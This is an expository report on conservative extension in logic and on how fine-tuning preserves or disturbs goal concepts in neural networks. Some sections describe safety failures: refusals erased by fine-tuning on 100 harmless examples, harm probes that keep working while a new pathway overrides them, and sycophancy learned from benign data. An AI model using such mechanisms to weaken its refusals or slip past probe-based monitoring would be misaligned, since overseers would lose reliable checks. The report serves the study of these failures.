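# Conservative extension as a way to keep goal concepts stable while a model learns

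## Goal concepts and the idea of extending without altering

AI alignment studies how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people intend. A large part of it is value specification, which means stating a goal for a system or training one into it. Every such goal depends on concepts. A machine that should protect a diamond needs some internal way to tell diamonds from glass, and a chatbot that should refuse harmful requests needs some internal way to tell them from harmless ones. In this report, a goal concept is a concept that the goal mentions, such as "diamond" or "harm", together with whatever represents it inside the system.

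The difficulty is that systems keep learning. Suppose that designers give a machine the goal of protecting every diamond at a time when it sorts stones by how they scatter light. Later it learns some chemistry and begins to sort them by what they are made of. The word in the goal is the same as before, but some dull, badly cut stones now count as diamonds and some brilliant imitations no longer do. In this case the designers would probably welcome the change. In other cases they would not, and in the extreme case nothing in the machine's new picture of the world corresponds to the old concept, so that the goal is no longer well defined, a situation that de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an ontological crisis. (An ontology, in this usage, is the set of entities, states and relations in terms of which a system models the world.)

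One proposed remedy is for the model to add new concepts while leaving the old ones exactly as they are. Logicians call a precise version of this idea conservative extension. It is a useful starting point because in logic we can state exactly what it means to leave the old part unchanged, and can prove whether a given addition does so.

### Conservative extension in logic

A theory, in the logician's sense, is a set of axioms written in a fixed vocabulary of names and predicates, together with everything that follows from them. Suppose that a theory T₂ contains all of T₁ and adds some new vocabulary and some new axioms. T₂ is a conservative extension of T₁ if it proves nothing new in the old vocabulary. That is, for every sentence φ that uses only the words of T₁,

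if T₂ proves φ, then T₁ already proves φ.

T₂ may prove further sentences, so long as each contains at least one new word. Under this proof-theoretic definition, a conservative extension of a consistent theory is itself consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including all those that use only the old words.

Conservative extension can also be defined using models instead of proofs. A model of a theory is a collection of objects, together with a choice of which objects each predicate applies to and which object each name refers to, that makes all the axioms true. T₂ is conservative over T₁ in this sense if one can expand every model of T₁ into a model of T₂ by interpreting only the new words and leaving the interpretation of the old words unchanged. *Interpolants and Explicit Definitions in Extensions of the Description Logic EL* (2022) uses this form of the definition.

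The model-theoretic condition is the stronger of the two. To see why it implies the other, suppose that T₁ does not prove some old sentence φ. Then T₁ has a model in which φ is false, and the condition lets us expand that model into a model of T₂. Since φ contains only old words, and the expansion does not change their interpretation, φ is still false there, so T₂ does not prove it.

An extension can pass the proof-theoretic test and still fail the model-theoretic one, because a language may be too poor to express a difference between models. *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies* (Botoeva, Konev and colleagues, 2018) gives an abstract example that can be put in terms of committees. Suppose the old theory says that every committee has a member, and the extension introduces the word "voting" with the axiom that every committee has a voting member and a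 non-voting member. It follows that every committee has at least two members. If the language can express counting, this is a new theorem in the old vocabulary, so the extension is not conservative. Without counting, the theorem cannot be stated, and the extension passes the proof-theoretic test. It fails the model-theoretic test in either case, because a model with a one-member committee cannot be expanded to satisfy the new axiom. Whether an addition has left the old concepts unchanged can therefore depend on how fine a distinction the language can express.

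### Persons and uploads

A small example shows both how the test works and how little it settles. Take an old theory with two predicates, Person and MustConsult, and one name, *a*. Its only axiom is that every Person must be consulted:

∀x (Person(x) → MustConsult(x))

The theory does not determine whether *a* is a Person, because *a* is a Person in some of its models and not in others.

Suppose we add the predicate Upload, for a human mind running on a computer, with the axiom that every Upload is a Person. This extension is conservative because any model of the old theory becomes a model of the new one if we let Upload apply to nothing. The new axiom is then true, since there are no Uploads to violate it, and everything about Persons, consultation and *a* stays the same.

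Next, add the sentence "*a* is an Upload". The enlarged theory proves that *a* is a Person, and hence that *a* must be consulted. Both conclusions use only old words, and the old theory proved neither of them, so the extension is not conservative. Now take a model of the old theory in which *a* is not a Person. Expanding it to a model of the enlarged theory would require *a* to be an Upload, and therefore a Person by the other new axiom. An expansion can't change the interpretation of an old word such as Person, so this model has no such expansion.

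The original axiom is unchanged, but a system that consults whomever its theory proves to be a Person would now consult *a*, which it previously had no grounds to do. Keeping all of the old material therefore does not guarantee conservativity. Inspecting the additions one at a time would not reveal the problem either, because "*a* is an Upload" is conservative on its own (let Upload apply to *a* and nothing else), and so is the axiom that every Upload is a Person. Together they prove "*a* is a Person", which is a new consequence in the old vocabulary. If the old theory had already contained that sentence, adding the same pair would have been conservative.

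Conservativity also does not determine which new cases fall under an old term. This matters more for keeping a goal stable, because a designer whose goal mentions persons would want to know which new cases count as persons. If the axiom about Uploads is replaced with its opposite, that no Upload is a Person, the extension is still conservative, by the same argument. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer a rule that brings every upload under the duty to consult over one that excludes every upload from the concept of a Person. Even adding both rules at once is conservative. Together they imply that there are no Uploads, but that sentence is in the new vocabulary.

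### Tonk and the meaning of old words

A well-known example from the philosophy of logic shows how an addition can corrupt what was there before. In 1960 Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", with two rules. From A one may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B" one may infer B. Together, the rules let one infer any statement from any other. For example, "snow is white" yields "snow is white tonk the moon is made of cheese", which in turn yields "the moon is made of cheese". The example challenges the view that rules of inference are enough to give a logical word its meaning.

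Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that people never define a connective from nothing. They already hold some view of what follows from what, and new rules are acceptable only if they extend that view conservatively. Tonk fails because it permits the inference from snow to the moon, which contains no "tonk" and was not available before. *Proof Theory and Meaning* (Restall, 2007) examines Belnap's reply in detail.

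Belnap also asked for uniqueness. Another invented connective, "plonk", has only one rule, which is that one may infer "A plonk B" from B. Adding it is conservative, but "A or B", "if A then B" and plain B all obey the rule, so the rule does not settle which of them "plonk" means. The case of the uploads has much the same gap, because conservativity restricts what the new material may do to the old but leaves much about the new material undetermined.

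Whether a connective passes Belnap's test also depends on the system it is added to. Restall shows that even the ordinary rules for "and" fail when added to a very sparse system whose only proofs have the form "q, therefore q". With "and", one can combine p and q and then extract q, which proves q from the two premises p and q. The sparse system had no such proof. *inferentialism structure and conservativeness* calls conservativeness a global property of a system, meaning that it depends on what else the system contains. Some philosophers have therefore looked for a condition they can check by examining the rules alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Constants* describes one such condition, harmony, under which what one may infer from a compound sentence must not exceed what the grounds for asserting it justify. Tonk violates harmony because one may assert "A tonk B" given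 only A and then conclude B.

Conservativity is usually linked to meaning through inferentialism, the view (associated with Robert Brandom, among others) that the content of an expression lies in the inferences it licenses. On that view, new inferences among old words show that the old words have changed meaning. However, the axiom that every Upload is a Person also creates a new way to conclude that something is a Person, and the conservativity test ignores it because "Upload" is a new word. If all of a term's inferential connections count towards its meaning, then "Person" has changed meaning even though the extension is conservative, whereas someone who counts only the connections among old terms can say that it hasn't. Logic doesn't settle which connections should count.

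### Checking enlarged ontologies for damage

Conservative extensions also have a practical use. Description logics are formal languages for writing ontologies, which here are documents that formally state the concepts of a domain and the relations among them. The healthcare ontology SNOMED CT contains more than 300,000 concept names, and, as Botoeva and colleagues note, someone who adds 50 more wants assurance that the meaning of the unrelated vocabulary stays the same. A similar worry arises when one ontology imports terms from another. For example, a group that describes its research projects with medical terms from an existing ontology may use those terms in a way that creates unintended consequences for the terms themselves.

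It is always safe to add an axiom that only defines a new name as an abbreviation for a combination of old concepts, because one can expand any old model by letting the name apply to whatever the combination applies to. Problems can arise only when an axiom does more than define a name.

Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter (2006), in *Did I Damage my Ontology?*, proposed that software should check for such trouble. They apply the proof-theoretic criterion to statements of the form "every C is a D", so the enlarged ontology must not entail any such statement in the old vocabulary that the original did not entail. Their example is an ontology of web services that starts with the axiom that every web service has a provider, an input and an output. A developer adds a special class of service that takes an integer and an array as inputs, and adds that no integer is an array. This extension is conservative.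 The developer then adds that services of this class also take a user ID, and that a user ID is neither an integer nor an array. This second extension is not conservative, because it rules out a service of the special class whose inputs are all integers or arrays, which the ontology previously allowed.

Ghilardi and colleagues use the term "witness concept" for a description that something could satisfy before the change but nothing can satisfy after it. Their algorithm computes one whenever an extension is not conservative, and the developer can then examine it to decide whether the change was intended. Leaving that decision to a person seems right, because many non-conservative changes are corrections or deliberate refinements, and the test cannot distinguish these from accidents.

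The check takes a lot of computation. For the basic description logic ALC, the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, though the algorithm's running time is only singly exponential in the size of the original ontology and doubly exponential in the size of the additions, which are usually small. In the worst case, even the shortest witness is triply exponential in length, too long for anyone to read. Ghilardi and colleagues also consider a version in which the developer protects only a chosen set of core terms and lets the others change. This is closer to what a designer of goals would want, since there is little reason to freeze every concept in a system to protect a few. But this version is harder to check, because the problem is doubly exponential in the size of the original ontology even when the addition is one fixed, trivial-looking axiom. *Conservative Extensions in Expressive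 Description Logics* (Lutz, Walther and Wolter, 2007) proves that no algorithm can decide the stronger, model-theoretic notion in general, even for ALC.

### From theories to networks

Most current AI systems have no axioms to check in this way. They are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple fixed function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate results are called activations, and the pattern of activations that an input produces is the network's representation of that input.

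Training changes a network's weights in many small steps so that its outputs on a set of examples come closer to the desired ones. The base model is the trained network before any new learning begins. Fine-tuning trains the base model further on new examples, and in full fine-tuning every weight may change. Training on something new often causes a sharp loss of earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

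The network analogue of a conservative extension is an enlarged network that behaves as before on old inputs, meaning the inputs on which the base model learned the earlier behaviour and on which its designers checked it. If f is the function that the base model computes, g the function that the enlarged network computes and D the set of old inputs, the requirement is that

g(x) = f(x) for every x in D.

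The simplest way to extend f without changing its output on old inputs is to write g(x) = f(x) + s(x), where s is the contribution of the new parts, and to ensure that s is zero on every old input. This corresponds to letting Upload apply to nothing. Several methods of adding capacity take roughly this form, including low-rank updates, which add a small trainable correction to a frozen weight matrix.

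The analogy between logic and networks is limited in several ways. In logic, the vocabulary determines exactly which sentences are old and which are new. A network has no such built-in division, so somebody has to choose the set D to supply one. A logical proof of conservativity also covers infinitely many sentences at once, whereas a test of g against f covers only the inputs tested, unless the construction forces s to be zero on a wider class.

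A less obvious difference is that a theory can leave a question open, as the old theory did with whether *a* is a Person, while a network gives some output for every input it can process. A classifier of persons will return a score even for a case unlike anything in its training. Because no such case is left open, an extension must either keep a score that nobody intended or override it.

The logics discussed so far are monotonic, so adding axioms never removes a conclusion and a check only has to cover unwanted new ones. *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation* (Jung, Koopmann and Knorr, 2025) contrasts these logics with logic programming, where enlarging the knowledge base can invalidate earlier inferences. Networks resemble logic programs in that a new component can cancel an old output as easily as it can add one, so a check has to cover lost outputs as well as unwanted new ones.

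An informal proposal from 2015 applied the idea to learning agents. If an agent's old concepts work well, learning a new concept should extend what the agent knows without invalidating it. For example, discovering that physics works differently at very large or very small scales should leave classical mechanics intact at moderate scales and accuracies. In terms of goals, a change of ontology is good if the decision judged best in the old terms remains the best. In the special case where the old ontology is a subset of the new one, the function that assigns values should extend to the new concepts while giving the old ones the same values.

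In the proposal's example from statistics, a regression model predicts students' SAT scores from demographic variables, and the goal is to minimize the sum of squared errors. Adding a variable that reduces the errors improves the model by its existing standard. Changing the goal, say to the sum of squared errors plus the new variable's coefficient, does not necessarily improve the model by that standard.

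The example is not a conservative extension in the strict sense. Adding a variable to a regression usually changes the coefficients of the old variables. If school funding and family income are correlated, the income coefficient in a model without school funding will include some of the effect of funding, and it will shift once funding is added. The predictions for the original students must change too, because a model that returned the same prediction for every old student could not reduce its errors on those students. The standard for judging the predictions stays the same. Similarly, newer theories in physics give slightly different numbers from classical mechanics even at moderate scales, where classical mechanics remains a very good approximation. So "extending without invalidating" might mean at least two things: keeping the outputs the same, or keeping the standard for judging them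 the same while the outputs improve. Strict conservativity requires the first, so it preserves old mistakes as well as old successes.

### Four things that may stay the same

When a network is updated, four different things about a goal concept may stay the same, and discussions of "preserving" the concept often do not distinguish them. One has to decide which to examine before asking whether the concept survives the update.

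- Weight preservation: the stored numbers in the old part of the network do not change.
- Activation preservation: old inputs produce the same activations as before. When they do not, the change is called representation drift.
- Readout preservation: a fixed readout still gives the same verdicts. A readout is a function, such as a linear classifier, that turns a representation into a judgement about a concept. If researchers train it on a model's activations in order to detect some property, it is a probe.
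- Role preservation: the concept still influences what the system does in the way it did before.

A toy network shows how these can differ. Each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is zero in all old inputs. One hidden unit computes the activation h = 1·x₁ + 0·x₂. A probe gives the verdict "harmful" if h is greater than 1. The system computes a refusal score of 1·h and refuses the request if the score is greater than 1. For an old input with x₁ = 2, the activation is 2, so the verdict is "harmful" and the system refuses. The table shows what happens to this input after various changes.

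| Change to the network | Old weights | Activation h | Probe's verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 | harmful | refuses |
| A new unit adds −1.5 to h | unchanged | 0.5 | harmless | complies |
| A new unit adds 1 to h | unchanged | 3 | harmful | refuses |
| A new unit adds −5 to the refusal score | unchanged | 2 | harmful | complies |
| Training reverses the sign of the weight on x₁ and of the weight on h | changed | −2 | harmless | refuses |
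| Training raises the weight on x₂ from 0 to 5 | changed | 2 | harmful | refuses |

In the three cases where a new unit is added, every old weight keeps its value, but the activation, verdict and action may still change. Freezing the old weights would guarantee that the old units' activations stay the same if nothing new fed into those units, so the guarantee also depends on how designers connect the new parts.

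A readout can be unchanged even when the activations change, as it is when h rises from 2 to 3 and stays on the same side of the threshold. This is common when there are many activations, because a linear readout depends on only one direction in activation space, and changes perpendicular to that direction do not affect it. If the activations on an old input are exactly the same, however, any fixed function of them is the same too.

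The case of the refusal score is the most worrying one for value specification. The harm detector still works perfectly, so inspecting it would reveal nothing wrong, but a new pathway outweighs it in the final decision. When the signs are reversed, the old probe fails completely even though the system behaves exactly as before, because the later weight changed in step with the earlier one. A probe's success or failure is therefore only weak evidence of whether a concept still plays its role in the system's decisions.

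The last row shows the problem of the uploads again. All old inputs give the same activations, verdicts and actions, so the concept would pass any test on them. But an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, which the base model would have classified as harmless, now has an activation of 5.

Of the four, weight preservation is the easiest to achieve, and it can sometimes be proved. *NORACL* (2026), which studies networks that add units as new tasks arrive, derives for a limiting case that learning a new task does not change the old units' weights. Showing that a concept also keeps its activations, readout and role requires separate evidence.

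In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on a series of tasks and examined what happened to its activations on the earlier ones. For each task they trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into a larger number of features, only a few of them active at a time. They treated these features as rough stand-ins for concepts. After the network had learned further tasks, many features that had been active on the original images no longer seemed active. The researchers then fitted a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones, and a large share of the missing features reappeared. When the network learned a second task with a method that trains it to keep reproducing its earlier outputs, the proportion of apparently deleted features fell almost to zero on one of the two datasets. Over a sequence of ten tasks, recovery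 tended to become less complete as more tasks intervened.

Much of what looks like forgetting is therefore drift. The information is still in the network, but in a form that the old readout cannot use. An engineer who still has the old images can easily fit the map. But a goal concept that acts through a fixed readout will not be repaired unless someone has kept inputs from the original task, noticed the drift and fitted a new map.

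## What full fine-tuning does to existing representations

Full fine-tuning is the usual way to teach a trained network something new, and it does not keep new learning separate from old. Methods that add capacity require extra memory and design effort, so they are worth using only if they protect old concepts better than full fine-tuning does.

### How a new task disturbs an old feature

Fine-tuning usually uses gradient descent. At each step, the training program measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some new examples (the loss), calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly (the gradient), and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The calculation does not include performance on the old task.

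A unit with weights w = (2, 0) scores each input by taking its dot product with w. An old concept depends on the input a = (1, 0), which scores 2. The new task contains the input b = (0.6, 0.8), which scores 1.2 but should score 0. The gradient is a multiple of b, so training subtracts a multiple of b from the weights. Subtracting 1.2b gives w = (1.28, −0.96), which brings the score of b to 0. But it also lowers the score of a to 1.28, even though a was not in the new examples. If an old readout classified scores above 1.5 as "harmful", it would no longer classify a that way.

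Suppose instead that the new input had been (0, 1) and its score also had to fall by 1.2. The weights would have become (2, −1.2), and a would still score 2. Both updates move the weights by the same distance, but the old score falls by 1.2 times a·b, the dot product of the old and new inputs. That dot product is 0.6 in the first case and 0 in the second. The damage therefore depends on the overlap between the directions the two tasks rely on.

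In a network with many layers, the overlap that matters is between gradients. Write g_old and g_new for the gradients of the old and new losses, η for the size of the step, and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss. One step on the new task then changes the old loss by approximately

−η g_old·g_new + ½η² g_newᵀ H g_new.

The first term raises the old loss when the two gradients point in opposing directions, which researchers call gradient conflict. But in a network that has learned the old task thoroughly, g_old is close to zero, so most of the early damage comes from the second term. H is the curvature, or how quickly the old loss climbs as the weights move away from their current values. A new task can therefore damage the old behaviour without gradient conflict, by moving the weights in a direction to which that behaviour is sensitive.

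### Measuring change inside the network

A drop in accuracy on the old task could come from drift or from a real loss of information, so researchers compare the representations themselves to tell which occurred.

A common index is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. One runs the network on the same inputs before and after the update and stores the activations in matrices X and Y, with one row per input. After subtracting each column's mean, one computes

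CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating or reflecting all the activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves it at 1. The sign reversal in the toy network of the previous section would therefore get a perfect score, although it made the old probe fail completely.

CKA can also fall when a layer has lost no information. If a layer has two uncorrelated activations that vary equally, multiplying one of them by ten lowers CKA to 0.71. CKA can also stay high when a concept is erased. Suppose one activation varies ten times as much as the other, and the one that varies less carries the concept of harm. An update that wipes out the harm activation leaves CKA above 0.9999. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a particular goal concept has survived.

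Retrained probes offer a more direct test. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari and colleagues (2022) fitted a new linear classifier to a network's activations on old data after each update, and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier fitted before the update. When an image classifier learned half the classes of a ten-class dataset and then the other half, its accuracy on the first half fell from 85% to 64%. The accuracy of the retrained probe on the last block of layers fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%, even though earlier researchers had measured a CKA of just 0.22 for that block. In a second type of network, the last block had a higher CKA, 0.66, but the probe's accuracy fell slightly more, by 6.1 points.

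This influential result showed that accuracy overstates how much information a network loses, but it is easy to overinterpret. A probe on the first block of the first network already scored 64%, so a fair part of any probe's score comes from simple features that almost any training on images would produce. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) repeats a related caution from van de Ven and colleagues that a successful probe does not by itself show that meaningful knowledge of the task remains.

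### Reusing a dictionary of features

Sparse autoencoders allow a finer comparison because they learn a dictionary of features that can be used to reconstruct a model's activations. If a dictionary learned on the base model also reconstructs the fine-tuned model's activations, the two models probably still share most of their features.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, tested whether dictionaries trained on base language models still work on the chat models fine-tuned from them. They replaced the activations of a middle layer with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted text. For the chat version of Mistral-7B, the loss rose from 1.70 to 1.80 with the base model's dictionary and to 1.78 with one trained on the chat model itself. On a scale where 100% means no increase in loss and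 0% is the result of setting the layer's activations to zero, the two dictionaries scored 98.85% and 99.01%.

The loss-recovered scale is generous, since setting a whole layer to zero wrecks the model and almost any reasonable reconstruction does far better. The base dictionary explained 60.9% of the variance in the activations, and the chat dictionary explained 69.2%. Kissane and colleagues also had to exclude unusually large activations, fewer than 1% of the total, because the dictionaries could not reconstruct them in the other model. The transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, where the base dictionary recovered about 25% of the loss, compared with 99% for the chat model's own dictionary. Fine-tuning had changed that model's weights by an unusually large amount.

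In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six pairs of newer models at three depths. Dictionaries trained on the base models left 7% to 8% more of the variance unexplained when applied to chat models processing chat conversations. Most of that increase (about 5%) also appeared when the base models processed the conversations, so only 2% to 3% came from fine-tuning.

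Fine-tuning kept the dictionary of features but changed when they were active, which Galichin and colleagues call feature drift. They picked out the 13% to 17% of tokens (words or pieces of words) on which the two models' activations differed most. On these tokens, only 10% to 50% of the features active in at least one model were active in both.

They then looked at refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier work had found a single direction in activation space that controls whether a chat model refuses, and they tried to rebuild it from the 64 features in each model that responded most selectively to harmful requests. Only 5 of the 64 were the same in the base and chat models. Removing the direction rebuilt from the chat model's features cut safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one rebuilt from the base model's features cut them only to about 70%. Some of the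 difference may come from the prompts, since the chat model read each request in its chat format and the base model did not. Even so, a designer monitoring the harm features identified in the base model would mostly have been watching the wrong ones after fine-tuning.

Crosscoders, which are used to find new features, learn a single dictionary for both the base model and the fine-tuned model. Researchers had assumed that entries with no apparent counterpart in the base model were concepts that fine-tuning introduced. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* finds that some of these concepts exist in both models and only looked new because of how crosscoders are trained.

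### Old computations in new uses

A network learns both features and the computations that combine them. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied these computations in networks small enough to analyze in detail. They trained one network mostly to count the letter *a* in a string, then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The network could therefore succeed by counting *a* as before and adding one, which is roughly what it learned to do. When the fine-tuning used small steps, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the original skill. Jain and colleagues call such a thin layer over an old capability a wrapper.

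Something similar happened in models that write children's stories. After fine-tuning had trained these models to avoid plot twists, 30 steps of retraining brought twists back in 44% to 88% of stories, compared with 31% for a model that had not previously been trained on twists. However, fine-tuning changed the old computation with larger steps and with training strings that offered no shortcut through the count of *a*.

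Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the same pattern in a full-sized language model, Llama-7B. The model had to read a list of which object is in which box and then say what a given box contains. They traced this skill to 72 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. With all other heads disabled, these 72 matched the base model's accuracy of 66%. After full fine-tuning on arithmetic, the whole model scored 82% and the same 72 heads alone scored 72%.

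When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic-tuned model afresh, they found 175 heads, including most of the original 72. This looks much like an extension, with new parts added to an old mechanism that still works. It is not a conservative extension, though, because the old heads became more accurate, which means their behaviour on old inputs changed. The change was an improvement, but nothing in the training method guaranteed that.

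Mechanisms related to safety may be less stable. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, cites work by Nguyen and colleagues showing that the way a model computes refusal depends on the fine-tuning method, and that some methods produce a distinct mechanism. Tsatsos also found that the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts in four base models had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in models fine-tuned from them. In the models trained on a stronger model's reasoning, directions for unrelated properties rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation may not be specific to safety.

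### Losing safety behaviour to harmless data

Jain and colleagues warned that if safety training adds only a wrapper, later fine-tuning on something unrelated might remove it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed this in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. After full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary, harmless instruction-following examples, the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered unsafely rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent this.

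The fine-tuning was fairly rough. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 69% to 55%, and after 5,000 examples it was 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. These figures probably overstate the damage that careful fine-tuning would do. Still, 100 examples reduced safety far more than knowledge, and that difference needs explaining.

Gradient conflict explains only part of the damage. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to select the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. For the standard Llama model, the unsafe share was then 53% with one method and 67% with the other, compared with 76% for random examples. Much of the damage remained even with most of the conflict removed, as one would expect if curvature also matters. The researchers also estimated curvature from the gradients of the model's refusals. After training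 on the 100 examples, the sharpest curvature in one component of the final layer was 11.2 times as high as before, compared with 1.2 times for answering science questions.

On their account, the model still recognises harmful requests, but the late layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. When they decoded the intermediate layers into words, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew faster. They also copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. This second result is weaker than it sounds, because almost no computation happens between the final layer and the output, so copying those activations is nearly the same as copying the answer.

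The better evidence is how easily the safe behaviour came back. Ten safety examples reduced the unsafe share to zero after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 did so after fine-tuning on 5,000. Ten examples seem too few to teach a model what harm is, so the concept had presumably survived and lost only its role in the decision. This closely resembles the toy network whose harm detector kept working while something else outweighed it.

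Harmless data can also teach a bad habit. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (*Selective Generalization*, 2025) trained a small model on greatest common divisor problems. In some examples, a user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answer was always right, so the model always agreed. After training, it agreed with wrong answers more often, including ones about capital cities and medical advice, even where it gave the right answer if asked directly. No single example was objectionable, so checking the data one item at a time would not have caught the problem.

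### Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning

The results so far come mostly from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model usually produces its own answers and training strengthens those that earn a higher reward. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared publicly released models before and after each kind of training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. (They count methods that learn from pairs of better and worse answers as reinforcement learning.)

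Mukherjee and colleagues think fewer weights changed mainly because the training answers resemble what the model would have written anyway. Explicit penalties for straying from the original model made little difference. The weights that did change were spread across nearly all parts of the network, so there is no untouched region where an old concept would be safe.

Some of the effect comes from rounding. Developers commonly store weights in a 16-bit format that cannot register a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), reinforcement learning pushes on most weights, but its steps are typically so small that most of the changes are lost to rounding. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) allows for the number format and still finds 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement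 learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised tuning. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the unchanged share shrinks as training continues.

The number of changed weights is weak evidence about concepts, since one changed weight can matter more than a thousand others. Activations are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion. In a preliminary comparison, Tsatsos found that activations after reinforcement learning were almost identical to the base model's, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 (1 means the same direction). For models trained by supervised tuning on a stronger model's reasoning, the similarity was 0.79 to 0.96. But those models had learned from 800,000 examples, so the amount of training may explain some of the difference.

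### Limiting drift without adding capacity

There are two standard ways to reduce forgetting while keeping the network the same size. Regularisation adds a penalty for changing things that matter to the old task. In elastic weight consolidation, for example, training minimises

L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where wᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the old task is to that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is a rough stand-in for the curvature term in the formula for damage, treating each weight separately. Other penalties apply to the network's outputs instead. Replay is simpler, and consists of storing some old examples and mixing them into the new training data.

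Davari and colleagues compared the two on a sequence of ten image tasks. Accuracy on the first task started at about 82%. After all ten tasks, it was 20.8% with plain fine-tuning and 36.2% with a penalty that makes the network reproduce its earlier outputs. Replay did better, reaching 52.1% with five stored images per class and 61.3% with twenty.

The ranking of replay and penalty methods can reverse when the aim is to preserve good behaviour in a language model. Azarbal and colleagues trained a model to give bad medical advice and used about 300 examples of good conduct to try to stop the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects. Replaying these examples by mixing them into the training data did not help. A penalty for departing from the original model's answers on the same 300 prompts worked much better, perhaps because it preserves the whole range of answers the model might give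 to a prompt, while replay supplies only one. In the divisor experiment, the most promising method removed the part of each update along the gradient for good behaviour, though the results varied a lot between runs.

All of these methods limit how well the network can learn new tasks. When Davari and colleagues made the elastic penalty strong enough to preserve an image classifier's original skill well, the network reached 38% on a later task of identifying birds, compared with 55% for plain fine-tuning. The old and new tasks share the same weights, so the more firmly a penalty holds those weights in place, the less they can change to fit the new task.

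## Progressive networks and parameter isolation

Parameter isolation gives each task its own weights and bars later tasks from changing them, which avoids the conflict between old and new tasks over shared weights. Its strictest forms are the closest neural networks come to conservative extension, because the old function provably stays exactly the same.

### A new column for every task

*Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2016) proposed a design made of columns, each a complete neural network for one task.

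1. Train column 1 on the first task.
2. Freeze all its weights.
3. Add column 2 with random starting weights. Each layer above the first receives input from the layer below it in column 2 and, through lateral connections, from the layer below it in column 1.
4. Train column 2 and the lateral connections on the second task.
5. Freeze these too, and repeat for the next task, with lateral connections from all earlier columns.

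Write h(k, i) for the activations of layer i in column k, with h(k, 0) as the input. Each layer computes

h(k, i) = f( W(k, i) h(k, i−1) + Σ_{j<k} U(k, j, i) h(j, i−1) ),

where W holds the column's own weights, U holds the weights of the lateral connections from column j, and f replaces negative numbers with zero.

For column 1 the sum is empty, because no column has a number below 1. The equation becomes h(1, i) = f( W(1, i) h(1, i−1) ), which contains nothing from column 2. All of column 1's weights are frozen, so given the same input, its first layer produces the same activations as before, and so does each later layer in turn. Column 1 therefore gives the same output as before on every input, including untested ones. This is stronger than requiring the same outputs on a chosen set of old inputs. It resembles the model-theoretic form of conservative extension, in which the old words keep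 their interpretation.

The proof requires both freezing and one-way connections. Column 1's weights affect column 2's output through the lateral connections, and without freezing they would be changed by gradient descent on the new task.

### Which old features the new columns used

Rusu and colleagues tested the design with reinforcement learning on altered versions of Pong, on Atari games, and on 3D mazes where an agent collects some objects and avoids others. They measured the average score over all of training, as a percentage of the score of a single network trained only on the target game. The table gives the means.

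| Method | Pong versions | Atari games | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning of a network trained on another game | 181 | 133 | 235 |
| Two columns, the first random and frozen | 134 | 96 | 185 |
| Progressive network, two columns | 209 | 132 | 491 |
| Progressive network, three columns | 222 | 140 | – |
| Progressive network, four columns | – | 141 | – |

New columns therefore learned at least about as well as fully fine-tuned networks, without damaging the old ones. A few mazes greatly raised the figure of 491, since the median there was 115, compared with 112 for fine-tuning. All the results are averages of the best three of 25 runs. With two to four columns, learning earlier games first helped on eight of the 12 Atari games and hurt on two.

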